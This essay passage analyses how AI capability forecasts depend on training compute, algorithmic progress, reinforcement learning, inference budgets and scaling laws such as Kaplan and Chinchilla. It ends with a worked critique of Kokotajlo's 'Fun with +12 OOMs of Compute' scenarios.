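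The last two rows also don't fit the expectation that ability follows training compute, which less than doubled between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already well ahead of Grok 4 on the ECI, at 155 against 147, and GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other index. Something besides the size of the training run must have improved a great deal in those fourteen months.

### Separating compute from better methods

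Better algorithms, better data and larger research budgets may also explain past gains in capability, since all of them grew along with compute. Comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way holds these factors roughly constant. Meta has published sizes and token counts for its Llama models, which are enough to calculate their training compute, and Epoch AI has scored the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

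| Models compared | Compute ratio | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 65B (2023) | 14× | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B (2023) | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (2024) | 9× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B (2024) | 6× | 3.5 | 5 |

With methods held roughly constant, a tenfold increase in compute raised scores by 5 to 15 points. The low figure in the last row might reflect diminishing returns, but it might also be noise, since each score is uncertain by several points either way.

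The same data can also be used to compare models with similar compute and different methods. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, used about 1.3 times as much compute as LLaMA 65B had fourteen months earlier and scored 6.6 points higher. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute explains perhaps 1.4 points, and the other 5.2 are equivalent to 2.7 times as much compute, or about 2.3× a year. This is probably an underestimate, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost a hundred times more text per parameter than the usual rule of thumb recommends. That makes a model cheap to run but uses training compute inefficiently.

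Larger statistical studies give higher numbers. Suleyman's figure of 2.8× a year matches *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 analysis of the years 2012 to 2023 by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. Epoch AI now estimates from frontier models that reaching a fixed ECI score takes about six times less training compute each year. With training compute growing 5× a year, a sixfold gain would mean that better methods contribute slightly more than half of progress, measured in orders of magnitude. At 2.8× a year, they would contribute about 40%.

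The sixfold figure for software probably includes some gains that came from compute used outside the final training run. Recent models score higher partly because they use more inference compute, and an analysis that compares scores only with training compute will attribute that improvement to better methods. Finding better methods also takes compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies devote a lot of their total compute to experiments that test which training recipes work best.

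#### Do better algorithms depend on scale?

Ho and colleagues' rate of improvement implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Thompson and five co-authors tried to find the innovations responsible. They removed important ones from small models, one at a time, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements documented elsewhere in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten, bringing the total to below 100×.

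Training models at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had only a modest advantage over the older LSTM design in small models, but the advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating that growth to the largest models brought the estimated total gain to 6,930×, most of it from the switch to transformers.

The earlier calculation of 14× annual growth in effective compute assumes that compute and efficiency grow independently. They do not if the value of a new method depends on the size of the run. Suppose a method saves a factor of two at one size, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With 1,000 times the compute, the same method would save a factor of 16 without anyone having improved it. In that case, a slowdown in compute growth around the end of the decade would also reduce the gains from algorithms.

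The result relies on extrapolating from experiments far smaller than frontier training runs. The transformer may also be an exception, since most of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested depended little on scale. Still, the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute has less support than it did before 2025.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

Developers know their own budgets, so they should be better able to explain their progress. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's internal capability index. One possible explanation was that AI had started to speed up AI research.

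Google DeepMind rejects that explanation in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company attributed the high score to more compute and organizational investment. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but humans had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

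By the end of November the company's explanation had shifted. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that the company attributes Gemini's advances to AI systems that help build their successors, and that AI agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next models. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the October report also found that some parts of research were becoming automated. But the October report is the better evidence on Argon because it is a formal assessment of this specific question. Even so, the phrase "compute and organizational investment" combines two of the things outsiders most want to separate.

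### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Averages over many tests can hide large changes in individual abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did much better. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then accuracy rose sharply. On MMLU, models scored close to chance up to about 10²² FLOP and did substantially better at 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP.

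If this pattern is common, a company planning a much larger model can't learn everything it needs from smaller ones. The next tenfold increase in compute might bring no useful gain on a task, or it might produce an ability nobody tested for.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 80% per digit, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count.

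"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero occasionally succeeded. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which required the answer to match exactly. Choosing a harsh enough metric also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks.

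The reply explains a lot of the original evidence, and Wei and colleagues had already noticed that models' underlying predictions could improve steadily while accuracy stayed flat. But customers often care about all-or-nothing scores. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an agent that fails at step 40 of 50 hasn't finished the job. Forecasters who see smooth progress on each step still have to work out when the whole task becomes reliable, and small errors in the per-step estimate become large ones over fifty steps. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 98% to 99% raises its chance of finishing all fifty from 36% to 61%.

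Later experiments suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) compared models by their *loss*, a measure of error in predicting text. On MMLU and some mathematics tasks, performance stayed near chance until loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even when the researchers scored the answers on a continuous scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) found that random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. The researchers trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points, and at some sizes only some runs learned a task. As models grew, the chance of a successful run rose gradually, though any one series of models could show an abrupt jump.

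Some sudden jumps in performance still appear when the metric is changed, but they occur on particular tasks. Scores averaged over dozens of tests have risen fairly steadily, so it is safer to plan for general improvement than for a specific ability on a specific date.

### GPT-4.5 and the move to reinforcement learning

Most of the growth in compute before 2025 went into *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the best-known example of more pretraining compute seeming to yield too little. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who tested the model early, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the ECI, while OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks earlier, scored 143. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o,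 and withdrew it from its developer service within five months.

GPT-4.5 gained 11 points over GPT-4 with roughly ten times the compute, which is within the range for the Llama models. Two years of better methods should have added several more points, so the return was on the low side, but it doesn't suggest that pretraining had stopped working. The result seemed like more of a failure than it was, mainly because another method could gain as much with less compute.

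That cheaper way was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code. The developer trains the model to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a competition exam for US high-school students, while o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whether that compute was used for reinforcement learning or for working on each answer. Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship in chess.

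DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough detail to compare the compute used to train two of its models. It made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3, an earlier model. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and R1 took about 147,000 more, or 5%. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining that much from a larger training run would have taken about 3.5 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates R1's efficiency, because R1 writes out long reasoning before each answer and so uses more compute every time someone runs it.

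Returns like these help explain why progress sped up while training compute kept growing at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90%. The first reasoning models came out five months later, so the timing doesn't fit perfectly. But since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

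Part of this was probably a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning started as such a small part of training compute that developers could multiply it by ten without making the whole run much larger. OpenAI did so between o1 and o3. xAI then used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which brought it roughly level with pretraining. Once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning cannot keep growing much faster than total training compute.

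Grok 4 also improved less than expected for its large compute budget. Transformer reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Grok 4 scored 147 on the ECI, between Claude Opus 4 at 143 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model.

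AI progress had not slowed by the middle of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that June, about where growth of 14 points a year from o1 would have put it. If progress since 2024 had come only from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, it should have slowed after Grok 4.

Developers can now also improve performance by using more compute at inference, separately from training. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra score the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but Argon writes an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Argon costs $1.99 per task at Google's introductory half price and will cost $3.98 without the discount, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for long answers every time a customer uses the model. A company that expects to improve its models this way therefore needs compute in proportion to its number of users, and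 the size of its largest training run is a poor guide to how much it will need.

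## Predicting performance from scaling laws

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it must choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance. It does this by training many small models, fitting a formula to their errors, and putting the planned compute budget into the formula. Forecasters use the same formulas to reason about budgets that nobody can afford yet.

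### Fitting the formula

These formulas predict a model's loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%.

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the paper introduced:

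*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The reducible error is the sum of *A*/*N*^α, the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β, the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*.

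The fitting works as follows:

1. Train models with many combinations of *N* and *D*. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.
2. Record each model's final loss.
3. Search for the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β that bring the predicted losses closest to the recorded ones. The usual measure of closeness, the Huber loss, penalizes large misses less than squared error would, so a few bad runs do not distort the curve.
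4. Repeat the search from many starting points, since any one search can get stuck on a mediocre answer. The standard grid, set out in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), has 4,500 of them.
5. Put the *N* and *D* of the planned model into the best formula.

The first step is hard because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training update changes the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different numbers of settings at each model size. They could see no scaling law with 4 settings and only an imprecise one with 64, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive, with the share of settings that came close to the best result rising from 8% for models with 4 million parameters to 28% for models with 134 million.

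### A thousand times more compute

The developer can choose two quantities in the formula, but under a fixed compute budget, raising one means lowering the other. A forecaster therefore has to work out the best split between them before predicting how far the loss falls as the budget grows.

1. Because *C* = 6*ND*, a model with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% fewer tokens.
2. The extra parameters shrink the first reducible term by α% of its value, and the missing tokens raise the second by β% of its value. At the best split these effects cancel, so α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β.
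3. This means that *N*^α has to grow in proportion to *D*^β. Combined with *C* = 6*ND*, that makes *N* proportional to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* proportional to *C*^(α/(α+β)).
4. Substituting either result into its own term shows that both terms fall in proportion to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does their sum, the reducible error.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which makes the combined exponent 0.155. With 1,000 times the compute, the reducible error falls to 1,000^(−0.155), or 34% of its starting value. (The paper's rounded coefficients give 35%.)

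Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found that these coefficients did not fit the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original search had stopped too early because the software averaged the errors instead of adding them. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original coefficients also implied around 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit is consistent with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

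The table applies both sets of coefficients to a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about what Chinchilla took.

| | 2022 coefficients | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (*E*) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Combined exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible error left at 1,000× compute | 34% | 29% |
| Reducible error left at 1,000,000× compute | 12% | 8.5% |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's budget | 1.918 | 1.974 |
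| Total loss at 1,000× | 1.770 | 1.863 |
| Total loss at 1,000,000× | 1.720 | 1.831 |

The refit predicts a smaller reduction in total loss than the original, even though its percentages look more optimistic. A thousandfold increase lowers the total by 0.11 under the refit and by 0.15 under the original. The refit treats more of the loss as irreducible, so the remaining loss shrinks faster but is smaller to begin with.

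The gap between the two predictions also widens, from 0.056 at the starting budget to 0.111 at a million times that budget. If compute kept growing, the gap would approach 0.124, the difference between the two values of *E*. Lourie and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted laws to several independent samples of small models. The laws agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely, and any long extrapolation depends on that number.

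Assumptions about irreducible loss can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale internal signals. When each version could have its own irreducible loss, the extrapolation favoured one version at very large sizes. When both were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, the other version stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues trusted the result at sizes close to those measured, which agrees with the conclusion the field took nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to reach.

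### Kaplan against Chinchilla

An earlier law had already misled developers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that, for a compute budget *C*, the best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data to *C*^0.27. Under this law, a developer with 1,000 times more compute should make its model about 155 times larger and train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, both should grow about 32-fold.

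Many developers built models in line with the 2020 advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and used the same number of tokens. To test their own law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

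Epoch AI's refit gives a rough estimate of how much compute Kaplan's proportions waste. If a developer starts with a well-balanced model and scales up its compute by 1,000× in those proportions, the larger model reaches a loss that the best proportions would have reached with about 460× the starting compute, so more than half of the budget is wasted.

Hoffmann and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of the Kaplan models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and poor tuning does the most harm in small models. Yet the Kaplan trends held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no visible deviation, so a close fit over a very wide range can still lead to poor decisions about how to spend the next budget.

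The 2020 law also has no irreducible term. It makes the total loss proportional to *C*^(−0.05), so a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 29%. In the two later fits, the same increase from Chinchilla's budget cuts it by 6–8%. Kaplan and colleagues said that the curve would have to flatten eventually, but a forecaster who extended it over many orders of magnitude would have expected far too much improvement.

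*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, which is why developers often train small models on far more text than the ratio prescribes. Under the refit, a developer could halve the size of a Chinchilla-like model and keep the same loss by spending about 26% more on training. Each token would then cost half as much to generate, which makes the extra training worthwhile for anyone with many customers.

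### How far predictions have held

The longest published test of such an extrapolation is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the final loss by fitting *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c* to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close. (OpenAI's wording is loose, and read strictly it guarantees only that the models used at most 1/1,000.)

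OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. In the formula for this prediction, the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, −ln(pass rate) is 4.6. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that number, the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, 32% and then 56% over three tenfold increases. A developer can predict this increase if it samples enough answers to measure the initial 1% pass rate.

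The coding prediction was made under easier conditions than the headline result suggests. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published the chart for the third-easiest group. It reported that its predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI could not predict some other abilities. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

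Most other tests cover much shorter distances:

- Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4–34 million parameters and checked it on one with 268 million, which takes roughly 60 times as much compute as the largest fitted model.
- *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing extrapolation methods, sets the target at 20 times the fitted compute. For language models that target is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly five million times less than GPT-6 Astra took.
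- *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) used seven large models that lay 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond about 400 others in compute. Even over that distance, newer formulas predicted the loss substantially better than Chinchilla's.

A company planning a run 1,000 times larger than its last one has a precedent in GPT-4, at least for predicting loss. But GPT-4 is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, and the prediction depended on training the small and large models in the same way. That may not be possible next time, because a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need more text than the indexed web holds. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that never saw the same text twice, so it does not cover training on repeated or generated data. There is no precedent for the trillionfold increases that some forecasters consider.

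### From loss to useful tasks

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in the task performance that buyers care about. Under the two sets of Chinchilla coefficients, Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by only 0.03 to 0.05, yet their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points. The two sets also give estimates that differ by 0.04 for how much a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss. If a given change in loss still corresponded to as large a change in score, that difference alone could mean several points on a comparable test.

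The usual way to get from a general measure of ability to a test score is an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

Here *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

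The shape of the curve makes the most interesting forecasts the hardest. If *s* is 1, a model five units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7% and one four units below scores 1.8%, a difference of about one question in a hundred. Near the middle, the same one-unit step raises the score from 38% to 62%. While every model is still on the flat part, it is hard to tell from the data when the steep part will begin. Ho and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

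Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A model that puts 40% on the right answer gets the question right if it spreads the rest evenly over three others, but wrong if it puts 45% on one of them. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, as well as that of the right one.

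*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had linked loss to performance. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. Changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task. A test of common-sense reasoning gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices.

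The 39% probably understates what a frontier developer can predict. It comes from small research models, many of them too weak to show a trend on harder tasks, and a developer can choose tests that suit its purpose. Still, the figure is another reason to plan for general improvement rather than for a particular ability at a particular amount of compute.

Forecasts may improve with better predictors than loss or compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. Across ten benchmarks, curves based on how well the model predicted expert solutions to the task were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for curves based on loss or compute.

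Developers can also skip the second step for some decisions. When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even if nobody can predict those abilities. A developer choosing between two designs can therefore pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues stress that this method stops working once the data change. A finance department also can't use it to predict what the company will be able to sell with the resulting model.

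### Curves for reinforcement learning

The formulas above describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning had no comparable law until recently. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) to fit this one:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*k*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, *R*₀ is its starting value, and *R*max is its ceiling. *C* is now the reinforcement learning compute alone. *C*mid is the amount of that compute that produces half of the possible gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

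With *k* at 2, close to the value fitted for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, a quarter of *C*mid brings 6% of the possible gain, *C*mid brings 50%, twice *C*mid brings 80%, and ten times *C*mid brings 99%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would add almost nothing. Returns diminish much more slowly under a pretraining law of the Chinchilla kind, because each further tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

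Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, then continued the run to 100,000. The results closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. Both tests succeeded, but they extrapolated by factors of only 2 and 2.8.

The ceiling depends on the recipe and can change a lot. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for longer slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches also raised it. The larger model beat the smaller one's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings, so a developer that relies on short runs to pick a method can choose the wrong one.

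It is also hard to find the ceiling before reaching it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that most affordable runs cover only the early part of the S-curve, and fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead:

*R* = *R*₀ + *b* × log(*C*/*C*ref)

*C*ref is a reference amount of compute, *R*₀ is now the success rate at that amount, and *b* is the gain for each unit of the logarithm. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both formulas fit the observed data almost perfectly. Predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the fitted compute, but less reliable for coding and planning.

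The two formulas give very different predictions for a thousandfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, the straight line takes a model from 40% to 70%, while an S-curve with a 61% ceiling predicts at most 61%. There isn't enough data yet to tell which formula is right for a given recipe. Developers will probably change the model, the problems and the method long before they use 1,000 times the compute on one recipe, and each change starts a new curve.

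*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning more closely than it predicted performance just before that training. If this holds for much larger models, a developer could combine pretraining scaling laws with those for reinforcement learning, although the resulting forecast would also combine their errors.

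### Curves for inference

A developer or customer can also give a finished model more compute for each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much this helps. They raised the number of tokens a model could use on each attempt and let it submit answers repeatedly. The table shows average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase.

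| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
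| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget is already large, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger barely improved scores. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about 8 points.

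Other researchers have found that longer runs can make agents worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and forced each agent to keep working until it used up its budget. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or declined, partly because the growing record of earlier work led them to abandon correct answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they score models differently. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, so their curves cannot fall. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. Their larger budgets also help more when the model can find out whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 if they did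 not. A programmer with good tests can get something like the larger gain, but a customer asking for legal advice usually cannot.

### Expensive runs as a preview of cheap ones

Spending more on inference now is a more direct way to look ahead than any fitted curve. If the cost of running AI keeps falling, a later system will do for a few dollars what a model can do today for $1,000. A company can pay the high price on a few dozen tasks to see what it might later offer to everyone.

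*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates how quickly the cost of running AI models might fall. It assumes that hardware improves about 1.5× a year and the efficiency of running models about 3×, and rounds the product down to 4×. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A thousandfold reduction would take five years. Prices for reaching a fixed benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by 5× to 13× a year depending on the study, and at 13× a thousandfold reduction would take less than three years. But those prices also reflect competition between sellers, which can't lower them indefinitely.

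Genewein and colleagues list feats that could become cheap in this way, including converting a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. This forecast is more useful to a software company than a prediction of a model's loss, because it concerns a task that customers already pay for.

Spending far more on a current model probably gives too pessimistic a preview of future models. McFadyen and colleagues compared newer models with older ones and found that the newer ones improved mostly by solving tasks that had been out of reach, and by solving them more reliably. Efficiency gains on tasks already within reach were less consistent, with no clear gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Spending 1,000 times more on an old model would therefore have missed much of what its successors could do, and would have shown almost nothing where the old model's curve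 had flattened.

An expensive demonstration can give too optimistic a picture of everyday use, because it often involves many attempts and a reliable way to pick out the good one. Falling prices make the attempts cheaper but don't provide a way to choose between them. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced models may need much more compute, and that in fields such as cyber-defence both sides would spend whatever they saved on running more AI. A company can reasonably expect today's abilities to become far cheaper, but its bill for the best available model may not fall at the same rate.

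## Asking what a trillion times more compute could build

Fitted curves are unreliable for compute budgets far larger than any that developers have tried. Some forecasters therefore start with an enormous budget and ask what engineers could build with it using existing methods. The answers are still guesses, but they describe specific projects, so other people can check how much compute each one would need and argue about whether it would work. A company can do the same exercise with a budget a thousand times its own.

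Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that every computer suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and communication to match. Over the next five years, researchers would have had the same ideas but far more compute to test them. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, each took around 10²³ FLOP to train, so their counterparts in this scenario would have had about 10³⁵ FLOP.

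That is about 100 million times GPT-6 Astra's training compute, and more than 5,000 times the largest run that the world's EUV machines could support in 2030. On hardware as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, it would use about 2,800 times the electricity the world generated in 2022. Kokotajlo wanted to find out how much compute would be enough, and did not expect anyone to have such a budget soon.

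### Five projects for 10³⁵ FLOP

**OmegaStar** is AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, making it about the size of a human brain. Larger models seem to need no more practice than smaller ones to reach a given level, so Kokotajlo estimated that OmegaStar would need at most 10²³ × 10⁷ = 10³⁰ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. It would then practise just as long on each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam, which would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 30% of the budget, although Kokotajlo wrote 10³⁴ and 10%. Predicting text, images and video and chatting with billions of people would use some of the rest.

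**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a transformer that has 10¹⁷ parameters and trains on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. At 6 FLOP per parameter per piece, training takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, six times Kokotajlo's figure of 10³⁴. That still fits the compute budget, but getting enough data is a problem. If each piece is a token, training requires 200 times as much data as the indexed web contains, and five times the top of Epoch AI's range for what could be available by 2030.

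Kokotajlo expected GPT-7's loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. This matches the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss keeps falling towards zero. Under either set of Chinchilla coefficients, no model could get below 80% of GPT-3's loss. GPT-7 might still be vastly more capable, but the size of the drop in loss no longer supports that conclusion.

After training, engineers would arrange many calls to GPT-7 into a kind of bureaucracy. Some calls would break a task into parts, others would do the parts or check them, and others would combine the results. Kokotajlo imagined 50,000 such bureaucracies making 100 million calls each, or about three years' work at one call per second. The engineers would keep the best ones, produce variations on them, and repeat this for 50,000 generations:

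50,000 × 50,000 × 10⁸ calls × 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per call = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP

A commenter pointed out, and Kokotajlo agreed, that running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, not 6, which lowers the total to 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The commenter also noticed that the estimate counted only one token per call. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, or 500 times the whole budget. The compute left after training GPT-7 would be enough for about 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations.

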